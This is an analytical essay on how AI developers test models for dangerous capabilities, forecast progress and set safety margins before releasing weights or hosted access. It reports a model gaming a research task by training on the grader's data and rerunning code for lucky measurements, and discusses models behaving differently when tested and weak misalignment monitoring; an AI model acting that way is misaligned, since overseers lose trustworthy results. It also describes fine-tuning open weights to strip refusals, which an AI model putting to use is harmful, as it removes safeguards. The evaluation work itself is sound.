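Any one of the 18 errors would have made the whole procedure fail. Participants using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 of these errors, compared with 6.6 for those using the earlier Opus 4.6, and the best procedure still had two. On its own, this suggests that the model was below the threshold. The attackers in the scenario had less training than the participants and would also have had to do the laboratory work.

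Other tests for the same threat did suggest a dangerous capability. Mythos Preview scored 0.574 on a set of virology questions that include images, while human experts averaged 0.221. More than a dozen specialists also tried to get dangerous help from the model. Their median rating was 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning that the model would save an expert meaningful time, and Anthropic treats that median as a meaningful sign of the capability. The company concluded that it was hard to be confident whether the model had crossed its threshold for known weapons, and applied strong safeguards anyway.

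That works for hosted access, but a developer that wants to publish weights must decide whether the evidence is good enough.

### Ruling a capability out and ruling it in

The tests gave conflicting results partly because some are harder than others. Failing an easy test is strong evidence that a model is far from the threshold, as Karnofsky pointed out. But passing it is much weaker evidence that the model is near the threshold, because the model may still be unable to spot a failed experiment or correct a novice's mistake.

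Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model is dangerous. It runs an easy test that a dangerous model would pass 99% of the time and a harmless one 60% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous falls to

(0.2 × 0.01) / (0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 0.6%.

If it passes, the chance rises only to

(0.2 × 0.99) / (0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 29%.

In the earlier calculation of expected losses, the developer should withhold the weights if the chance of danger is above 1%, and also withhold hosted access if it is above 10%. If the model failed the test, both kinds of release would be allowed. A pass would not change the decision, because the 20% chance of danger estimated before the test already ruled out both.

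This reasoning assumes that a dangerous model would almost always pass the test. It might fail if the testers wrote poor instructions, gave it the wrong tools or let it refuse. If weak elicitation made a dangerous model fail 20% of the time, and the other figures stayed the same, a model that failed would still have an 11% chance of being dangerous. That is too high for either kind of release. Elicitation therefore matters most when a developer wants to use a low score to justify publication.

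The test setup can greatly change a model's score. On a task to make a piece of AI software run faster, Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speed-up with Anthropic's standard tools, short of the 200-fold speed-up that Anthropic equates with eight hours of human work. With an experimental set of tools, it achieved a 427-fold speed-up, above the 300-fold that Anthropic equates with 40 hours. Anthropic also found a bug that had limited some models to a fifth of the text they could handle at once, though fixing it did not change the company's conclusions.

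To reduce such errors in its automated biology tests, Anthropic rewrote its instructions after examining failed attempts, gave the models suitable tools, and tested several versions from different points in training. It then reported the highest score, which is the right choice for a test meant to rule out a capability, since an attacker will also use whatever works best.

Scores can also be too high. In one research task, Mythos Preview found the grading program's data and trained its own forecasting model on it. Anthropic was able to exclude runs like this only because it had checked the records of what the model did.

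### Limit evaluations

Karnofsky proposed limit evaluations for models that pass the easy tests. These are the hardest relevant tests that a developer could run within a year or so. A limit evaluation for biological and chemical weapons might test whether an AI model can guide an amateur through all of a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon.

Such a test would be slow and expensive, and Karnofsky did not expect developers to run it for every model. He saw it partly as a fallback in case capabilities advanced quickly, and partly as a target for designing cheaper tests. A cheaper test is useful if a model that fails it would almost certainly fail the limit evaluation too. For the amateur's task, a developer might check whether the model can diagnose a failed experiment from a novice's vague description. If it can't, the developer has little need to run the limit evaluation with amateurs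 in a laboratory.

A model that passes a limit evaluation might still not be dangerous, because success in a controlled setting may not carry over to the outside world. But the developer has no practical tests left at that point. According to Karnofsky, it should arguably assume a strong possibility that the model has the dangerous capability and act accordingly. A developer that follows this rule will sometimes hold back a harmless model, but for open weights that seems worth accepting.

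How many people the test needs depends on the threshold. For Karnofsky's 10% tripwire, 30 amateurs might be enough. If the true rate were 10%, the chance that all of 30 amateurs would fail is

0.9^30 ≈ 4%,

so 30 failures would be fairly good evidence that the rate is lower. Ruling out a rate of 1% with similar confidence takes about 300 amateurs. In the example of the twenty groups, publishing weights exceeded the risk limit once each group's chance of success reached 0.15%, and ruling that out would take about 2,000. A developer could realistically check the 10% tripwire this way, but for the stricter threshold it would have to combine smaller trials with other evidence.

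### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The largest public trial of this kind began in June 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The companies' filters for dangerous content were off.

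Over eight weeks, each participant could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory and attempt five tasks that resemble parts of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received safety training but no scientific instructions, and had to work out for themselves which materials to use. The assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was how many participants completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

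So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect, and its result doesn't show that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and those in the AI group who succeeded did so about six days earlier on average. The researchers also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and a larger share of the AI group reached the step in 21 of them. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues combined results from all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to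 2.62.

In the example of the twenty groups, open weights exceeded the risk limit once the model multiplied an attacker's chance of success by 1.5, while hosted access with good safeguards exceeded it only at a factor of 11. If the trial's figures carried over to an attack, they would be good evidence that the models were below the threshold for hosted access, but they would not settle whether the models were below the threshold for open weights. The figures may not carry over, though, since an attack involves many tasks and small gains on each could add up.

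AI has helped novices much more on computer-based biology tests than in the laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on such tests from about 5% to over 17%. A developer that relied on these tests alone might overestimate how much its model helps in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices can't always recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Participants with AI rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells.

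The trial tested only models from mid-2025, and newer tools designed for biology make fewer of the mistakes that held participants back. Novices may also get better at using AI. Four in ten participants with AI never uploaded an image, although the models could have examined photographs of their work.

The result also does not apply to experts, who can correct a model's mistakes and may gain more from it. The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, which is what a developer needs before it publishes weights.

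### Testing open weights after hostile fine-tuning

When a developer tests the version of a model it plans to release, a low score may mean only that the model refused to answer. Users can fine-tune open weights to remove refusals and add abilities, so the developer has to do the same and test the result before deciding whether to publish the weights.

OpenAI tested the worst-case risks of gpt-oss, the pair of open-weight models it released in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could. They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch.

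The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for answering harmful requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero with little loss of ability. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist questions, including laboratory procedures into which another model had inserted errors. For hacking, they trained it on 264 security puzzles and reserved a professional-level set for the final test.

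On one biology test, refusals had concealed the model's ability. The released model scored zero because it refused every question, while the fine-tuned version beat the approximate expert score of 20%. That version still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its High level for both biology and cyberattack. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On outside tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than an open DeepSeek model with web access.

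The training made little difference to hacking performance, and o3 remained ahead. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time, rather than a lack of hacking knowledge. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but doing so against a live system would probably attract attention.

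These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. OpenAI argued that gpt-oss was no more capable overall than o3, that o3 was below the High level, and that other open models already came close to gpt-oss on most biology tests. This is a much better basis for publishing than a count of refusals, but it depends on OpenAI having classified o3 correctly, and the company was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High for biology.

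Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other open models they compared with gpt-oss, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what attackers could already download. But they may have underestimated what attackers could eventually do with gpt-oss, because their training data were limited and their tools fairly simple. People can also apply methods from 2026 or later to weights published in 2025, and no test on the release date can fully measure the effect of those methods.

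The study also provides some evidence on removing dangerous knowledge. OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability for which OpenAI had not reduced its use of those datasets.

DeepSeek's December 2026 policy includes part of such a test. According to *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (新京报, 2026), the company asks what a model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the safeguards available for a given form of release reduce the risk enough. For open weights, DeepSeek runs extra tests without the filters on its servers, but the model keeps the refusals it learned in training. To match OpenAI's test, DeepSeek would also have to fine-tune the model as an attacker might.

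### When models pass the tests

By 2026, the best models had passed many of the tests that developers had used to rule capabilities out. Mythos Preview solved all 35 security puzzles that Anthropic used from Cybench, a public set, in each of ten attempts, and the company no longer considers the set informative enough about leading models. It reached the same conclusion about its automated AI research tasks, which it had once used as evidence that models lacked the skills to speed up research dramatically. If harmless and dangerous models all pass a test, a pass doesn't change the 20% chance of danger in the earlier example.

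Anthropic acknowledged that this left it with less certain methods. For AI research, it asked 18 employees about the model. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. For the previous model, such numbers had fallen after Anthropic discussed the question further with employees. It suspected the same would have happened this time, but it did not hold those discussions.

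Anthropic combined results from many tests into a single score and found that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where it divided the period. After interviewing the people involved, it attributed the gains to human research rather than to help from AI. It called this its most direct evidence and the evidence it could least substantiate in public.

Anthropic placed Mythos Preview below its AI-research threshold mainly because, in daily use, the model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. The executive responsible for the policy made this judgement, and Anthropic was less confident in it than in its judgement of any earlier model.

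Judgements by a developer's own staff have some value, because people who work with a model every day notice weaknesses that a short test can miss. In one case, Mythos Preview ran about 160 further experiments after optimising a program, mostly repeating the same code to get a lucky measurement, which a good researcher would not do. But outsiders can't easily check these judgements, and the people making them work for the company that wants to use the model.

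Outside testers can set problems that are still hard enough to show differences between models. One group gave Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem, and the model found four of the five main insights, while Opus 4.6 had found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and implement those four. Missing the fifth is weak evidence of a limit on the model's ability, because it had little time for experiments.

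Evaluators still need judgement when they have more access to a developer's internal data. METR (2026), in its original review of Anthropic's February risk report, did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. METR later saw extensive internal data for its October assessment, and found that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations.

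A developer can limit its own discretion by saying in advance which results would change its decision. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) recommend in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that companies choose measurable signs of risk and specify how well safeguards must work once a model shows each one. They graded the policies of twelve companies, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many policies used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a way to measure them.

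Testing for misalignment, a model's tendency to pursue aims its developer did not intend, is harder still, because a test that shows a model has an ability does not show whether or when the model would misuse it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk was low partly because the company's models were unlikely to be very capable of acting covertly, but acknowledged that they might be better at this than the company believed. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently in real use.

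*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed this argument for METR. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, not because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. They had seen only the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it removed nothing.

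If the risk is low mainly because models have limited capability, that reason weakens with each more capable model, and developers need good capability tests to know how far it still holds. Evidence that a model behaves well also gives much less assurance for open weights than for hosted access, because users can retrain open weights.

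## Early-warning signs and safety margins

Even a good capability test measures only what a model can do on the day of the test. A developer that plans to withhold dangerous models also needs some idea of how soon it will build one, so that it can finish its safeguards and stop publishing methods that would help others build one. It can use a leading indicator, a measure that changes before the dangerous capability appears. The lead time should be fairly predictable. It should also not be too long, because a score that began rising five years before the danger would be little help in deciding about the next model.

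Much of the evidence of AI progress comes too late to serve as an early warning. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* shows that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But revenue lags behind capability, because customers pay for an ability only after a company has put it on sale.

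### Measures that might move first

A developer can first test a model on an easier version of the dangerous task. A model that can't yet guide a novice through a whole laboratory procedure may already manage some of the steps, or succeed occasionally. In its tests of autonomous ability, Anthropic's original 2023 policy counted a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, because further work could probably turn a 10% success rate into a much higher one.

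Researchers know little about how well easier tasks predict harder ones, and the evidence from biology is discouraging. Access to AI more than tripled novices' accuracy on computer-based tests, but Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in the laboratory. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose checking how well a safe stand-in task predicts results on similar tasks, and suggest requiring it to explain more than a quarter of the variation. A task could pass that check and still leave almost three quarters of the variation unexplained, and the check does not include the dangerous task itself.

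Another indicator is the length of the tasks that models can complete. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defined the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. According to Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Anthropic reported in June 2026 that the length of task its models could reliably complete was doubling about every four months. Suppose a cyberattack would take an expert 20 hours and today's models can complete five-hour tasks. The models need two more doublings, which would take eight months at that pace, or fourteen months at METR's estimate of the earlier trend, one doubling every seven months. This calculation assumes that progress on software tasks carries over to the attack and that an attacker needs a 50% success rate. An attacker who can keep trying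 may need a much lower rate.

Time horizons have also become hard to measure just as they have become most relevant. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR staff member described agents that had done better than their measured horizons suggested, writing a web browser or a compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. The staff member doubted that METR could write enough long software tasks to keep up. By November, METR evaluators Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting the same difficulty in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

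A combined index gets round part of this problem by putting many benchmarks, or standard tests, on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, assume that

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α is 2, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 88% and a model two units above scores 98%, so the benchmark soon stops distinguishing good models from better ones. The index can then rely on harder benchmarks.

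Ho and colleagues fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models. The resulting capability figure explained 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), while the typical single benchmark explained 62%. This shows that two measures of current ability agree, but not that either can predict future ability. The index would have done fairly well as a forecast. A straight-line projection from September 2024 would have been slightly too low over the next year, probably because it did not account for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

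The index can also serve as an alarm for faster progress. In simulations with moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. But it also gave a false alarm in 38% of simulations in which nothing had changed. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that progress has doubled, and the alarm would catch a real doubling 90% of the time. After an alarm, the chance is

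(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.38) ≈ 21%.

Ho and colleagues recommend treating that as a reason to investigate further. They applied their method to real data and found that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.95 in spring 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) later found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

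Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that no existing measure of AI capability has equal units the way the Celsius scale does. Suppose a model's time horizon rises from one hour to two in the first year and from two to eight in the second. Progress in the second year was twice as fast measured in doublings, but six times as fast measured in hours. A threshold defined as a doubling of the pace therefore depends on the scale, so the developer should name the scale in advance.

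None of these indicators measures harm. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a more direct forecast, based on the uplift ratio: people's performance with AI divided by their performance without it. Large trials with people take months, but benchmark scores are cheap. Researchers would take models that had been through trials and fit an equation such as

uplift = β₁ × (biology score) + β₂ × (score for following instructions) + …

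The developer would enter a new model's scores and run a new trial if the predicted uplift passed a set limit. Vaccaro and colleagues have not tested this, and there is little data to test it on. Of nine public evaluations they list, four reported no uplift ratio and only one published its data. Results also vary between trials. On drafting plans to acquire biological weapons, Anthropic measured an uplift of 2.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one trial and 1.5 in another. The newer Sonnet 4 scored 1.7 in the second trial, so the gap between the two models was smaller than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet's own two results.

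### Placing a safety margin

Because these forecasts are imprecise, a developer has to set its threshold below the capability level at which it expects danger to begin. This safety margin has to cover the progress a model can make between tests and any ability the tests miss.

Anthropic's 2023 policy expressed its safety margin in effective compute, which counts better training methods as extra computing power. The company would test a model during training after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. It designed the tests to give a warning below the capability level it was worried about, and aimed for a buffer of sixfold effective compute. The buffer was larger than the interval between tests so that training could safely continue while evaluators worked.

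If effective compute grows g-fold a year, an n-fold increase takes log n / log g years. In the worst case, the model passes the warning level just after a test, and Anthropic doesn't notice until the next one, when effective compute has grown almost fourfold. Of the sixfold margin between the warning level and the dangerous level, a factor of about 6/4 = 1.5 is then left.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Time between tests (fourfold) | Full margin (sixfold) | Margin left in the worst case (1.5-fold) |
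|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 7.2 months | 9.3 months | 2.1 months |
| 30-fold | 4.9 months | 6.3 months | 1.4 months |
| 100-fold | 3.6 months | 4.7 months | 1.1 months |

An apparent margin of nine months may leave the developer only two months to do everything it has to do after the warning. Doubling the pace of progress, from tenfold to a hundredfold a year, halves every figure.

Progress can also be uneven. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examined the jump from Anthropic's Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, which came out two months later. Judging by Anthropic's chart, the new model gained about eight points on the company's capability index, which had previously taken around six months. Anthropic's highest estimate of the speed-up implies 8.6 months of ordinary progress. If effective compute ordinarily grows tenfold a year, that equals about a 5.2-fold increase, so a single new model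 could have used up most of a sixfold margin. Whether dangerous abilities can arrive even more suddenly is disputed.

Open weights need a wider safety margin than hosted access because the margin has to cover any improvements users may make for as long as they keep copies. If better tools and fine-tuning eventually increased the published model's effective compute tenfold, a sixfold margin would not be enough, even if the test on the release date was perfect.

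Anthropic loosened this scheme in October 2024. It kept the fourfold figure as one trigger for a full round of tests, but applied it to performance in areas relevant to the risks. The other trigger became six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation, up from three. Anthropic also replaced the sixfold buffer with an informal staff forecast of whether further work was likely to raise a model's results before the next round. This let the company adjust its margin to each model, but removed a number that outsiders could check. The 2026 policy relies more on periodic risk reports, and its threshold for AI research covers progress the company expects as well as progress it has observed.

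The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary code that developers can use to show compliance with the AI Act, also requires forecasts. Signatories must define tiers of risk and estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but must explain their assumptions. The code also requires a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation, improvements after testing and the accuracy of similar past assessments. A developer whose earlier forecast dates were six months too late would therefore have a reason to start acting six months sooner. The code doesn't specify what the developer must do as the forecast date approaches.

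### AI-accelerated research at Anthropic

Anthropic's threshold for AI research, a doubling in the pace of progress that AI could plausibly explain, is a current test of these ideas. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company compares the pace with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its assessment of Anthropic.

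For that assessment, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026 and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's version of a combined index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

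METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Lorica also points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the pace on messier work is less certain.

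The index has a range of 1.5 to 2.8, so it cannot show on its own whether Anthropic has passed a threshold of two. The company had already faced this problem in August, when it wrote in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97, and that METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

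People outside the company also had less data for judging the pace of progress. Mowshowitz argued that the public models alone were consistent with one jump at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace. The steady acceleration became clear only when METR added models that Anthropic had not released.

Researchers' productivity might have given an earlier warning, because it has to rise a lot before overall progress doubles. In the earlier example, compute and the efficiency of training methods each normally triple every year, so doubling the pace meant 81-fold annual growth in effective compute. If compute still only triples, better methods have to provide the remaining factor of 27. That much improvement normally takes three years, so methods must improve three times as fast as usual.

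Finding better methods takes experiments as well as researchers. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally, so with a fixed amount of computing for experiments, tripling the pace takes 3² = 9 times as much research labour. Cotra estimates four to nine times, perhaps ten by now, because the easiest improvements are found first. Anthropic staff informally reported about twelve. By the same arithmetic, researchers who worked twice as fast would speed up overall progress by only about 20%. A reliable measure of productivity would therefore start to rise well before the company reached its threshold.

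It is hard to measure how much AI speeds up research. Goldstein reports that by the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer was producing eight times as much code per day as two years earlier, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more research. METR thought the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about overall risk, because the sample was small and people answer such questions inaccurately. It also criticised the report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

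### Acting on a forecast

In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, in a further amendment to its prospectus, it announced that it had done so, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" and not on its current models. The day before, its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had put that model below the threshold, with some uncertainty. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

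Acting on the forecast avoided a long argument about whether the true figure was 1.9 or 2.1, and gave Anthropic a reason to prepare before it had the models it was worried about. A false alarm would burden the company fairly little, and less than withholding a model would, because this threshold mainly requires security, monitoring and a published risk assessment. By the earlier formula, the more benefit a developer gives up by taking a precaution, the higher the chance of danger must be to justify it. A forecast strong enough to justify extra security may therefore be too weak to justify withholding a product.

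A threshold that relies on a developer's expectations is harder for outsiders to check. They can repeat a published test, but they can't observe what a company expects, and Anthropic had removed much of the evidence that might have let them judge for themselves. A company could also announce a threshold early to appear responsible or impressive, or put it off by forecasting slower progress. A forecast trigger is easier to check if it includes a probability and a date, such as "at least a 20% chance within six months". OpenAI's 2018 charter came close to this with its two-year condition for helping a rival. Outsiders could compare several such forecasts with what happened.

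Forecasts are most useful for deciding whether to publish methods, because tests of current models can't settle that question. A developer that expects dangerous models within a year has good reason to keep a new training method secret if others would take two years to discover it. Before a release of weights, a forecast can show when to prepare stricter tests, but the developer can examine the finished model before deciding. Withholding a weak model because a later one may be dangerous would prevent little harm.

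### Which way forecasts have erred

Several people who follow AI closely have recently underestimated its progress. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* says that its author's earlier speculation about the pace of development "completely failed to anticipate" the jump at Mythos Preview. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR staff member no longer found it very plausible that agents would still struggle half the time with 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress.

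Forecasts of how much AI would speed up research were too low. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. Mowshowitz also puts the acceleration several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress.

This record is a reason to set wider margins than an unbiased forecast would need, but it isn't enough to determine how much wider. People may be more likely to write about a forecast that failed than about one that came true, so these examples could exaggerate the bias. The forecasts are also not fully independent, because a single unexpected advance, such as reasoning models, can make many of them too low at once.

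Even a modest underestimate of the pace of progress leaves a developer with less time to prepare. About six weeks before METR estimated the speed-up at 1.9, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put it at 1.5 or more. If effective compute normally grows tenfold a year, a sixfold margin lasts 6.2 months at 1.5 times that pace and 4.9 months at 1.9 times. A developer that planned for 1.5 when the pace was 1.9 would have lost more than five weeks of preparation.

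## Whether capabilities appear too suddenly to forecast

A safety margin helps only if a model shows some sign of a dangerous ability before fully acquiring it, so even a wide margin may give no warning if the ability can go from absent to dangerous between tests. A combined index of AI progress can't rule this out, because it averages many abilities and may hide a jump in one. Emergence is the appearance of an ability that weaker models showed little sign of, and researchers have disagreed since 2022 about how often it really happens.

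### Abilities that appeared only in larger models

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and lists dozens of examples. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then scores jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Scores for Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump, but only at about 10^23 FLOP. A developer therefore can't assume that an ability will appear at the same compute as it did in another developer's model. Better training data can also make an ability appear with less compute.

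Another of their examples is Word in Context, which tests whether a model understands how a word's meaning depends on the sentence around it. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing when given one example, and its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be the reason. Google's PaLM, trained with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, later passed the test without the major design changes they had proposed, so the earlier flat scores did not mean that such models couldn't learn the task.

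Some of these jumps may look sharper than they were because the models tested were far apart in size. The two PaLM models on either side of the Word in Context jump differed about eightfold in training compute, and nobody tested one in between. Anthropic's 2023 policy, by comparison, required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute.

### How the choice of metric can create a jump

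In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a model's chance p of getting each token right rises smoothly as models grow. If a test gives credit only when all L tokens are right, and errors are independent, then

accuracy ≈ p^L.

A ten-step task scored all or nothing shows the effect.

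| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of steps right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

If a test gives credit only when all nine steps of a task are correct, a model that improves steadily from five correct steps to nine seems to have suddenly gained a new ability. A small test makes this worse because it can miss a low success rate. A model that succeeds 0.1% of the time has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on 100 tasks, and testers would need about 3,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing even one success.

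Schaeffer and his co-authors checked this explanation on GPT-3 models. When they measured how far each answer was from the correct string of digits, performance on multiplication and addition improved smoothly with size. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but used many more problems, even the smallest model did better than chance. They then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two measures. One required an exact match with the right answer, and the other counted only whether the model's top choice was correct. They also produced apparent emergence in simple image-processing networks by choosing a strict enough measure.

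Schaeffer and colleagues argued only that some reported emergent abilities seemed to be mirages, not that language models can't have them. Wei and colleagues had already considered whether scoring without partial credit explained the jumps. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the probability small models assigned to the right answers rose with model size while their scores stayed flat. But they thought the scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, since jumps also occurred on tests where the model only had to choose an option.

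For such tests, Schaeffer and colleagues recommended the Brier score, which takes into account how much probability the model gave each option. When they applied it to LaMDA, the jumps disappeared. But other studies have still found jumps. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports results on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese. Even by the Brier score, models began to improve only once their pre-training loss, a measure of how badly they predict text, fell below a certain level. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, also found jumps on MMLU and a test of common sense when they used a continuous measure.

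An average can hide progress too. In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) divided test questions by difficulty and found that models' scores on easy and hard questions initially moved in opposite directions as the models grew. If accuracy on the easy half of a test rises from 30% to 36% while accuracy on the hard half falls from 24% to 18%, the overall score stays at 27%. The overall score rose sharply once performance on the easy questions, after a period of decline, began to improve again. Wu and Lo used the separate trends to predict when the sharp rise would begin, which a developer could not do from the average alone.

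The choice of metric seems to explain many of the reported jumps in capability, but not all. A developer can learn a lot by recording partial success and separating questions by difficulty, both of which cost much less than training a model.

### When the harm itself is all or nothing

An attacker may gain nothing from a procedure that is 90% correct, so an all-or-nothing score may track harm better than a smooth measure does. Snell and colleagues point out that the measure policymakers care about most may be discontinuous for this kind of reason. A smooth measure helps with forecasting only if the developer tracks it and knows how it relates to the harm.

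Anthropic's test of written virus procedures, in which any one of 18 critical errors was fatal, is a useful example. If every error were equally likely and independent of the others, the average error counts would put the chance of a flawless procedure at

(1 − 6.6/18)^18 ≈ 0.03% with Opus 4.6,

(1 − 4.3/18)^18 ≈ 0.7% with Mythos Preview, and

(1 − 1.8/18)^18 ≈ 15% at Anthropic's cutoff.

The average falls by 2.3 errors between the first two figures and by 2.5 between the last two, but the chance of a flawless procedure rises by less than one percentage point in the first case and by about 14 in the second. A developer that recorded only flawless procedures would probably have seen none from either model and could have been surprised by the next one. Anthropic counted errors, so it could see the improvement while a flawless procedure was still very unlikely.

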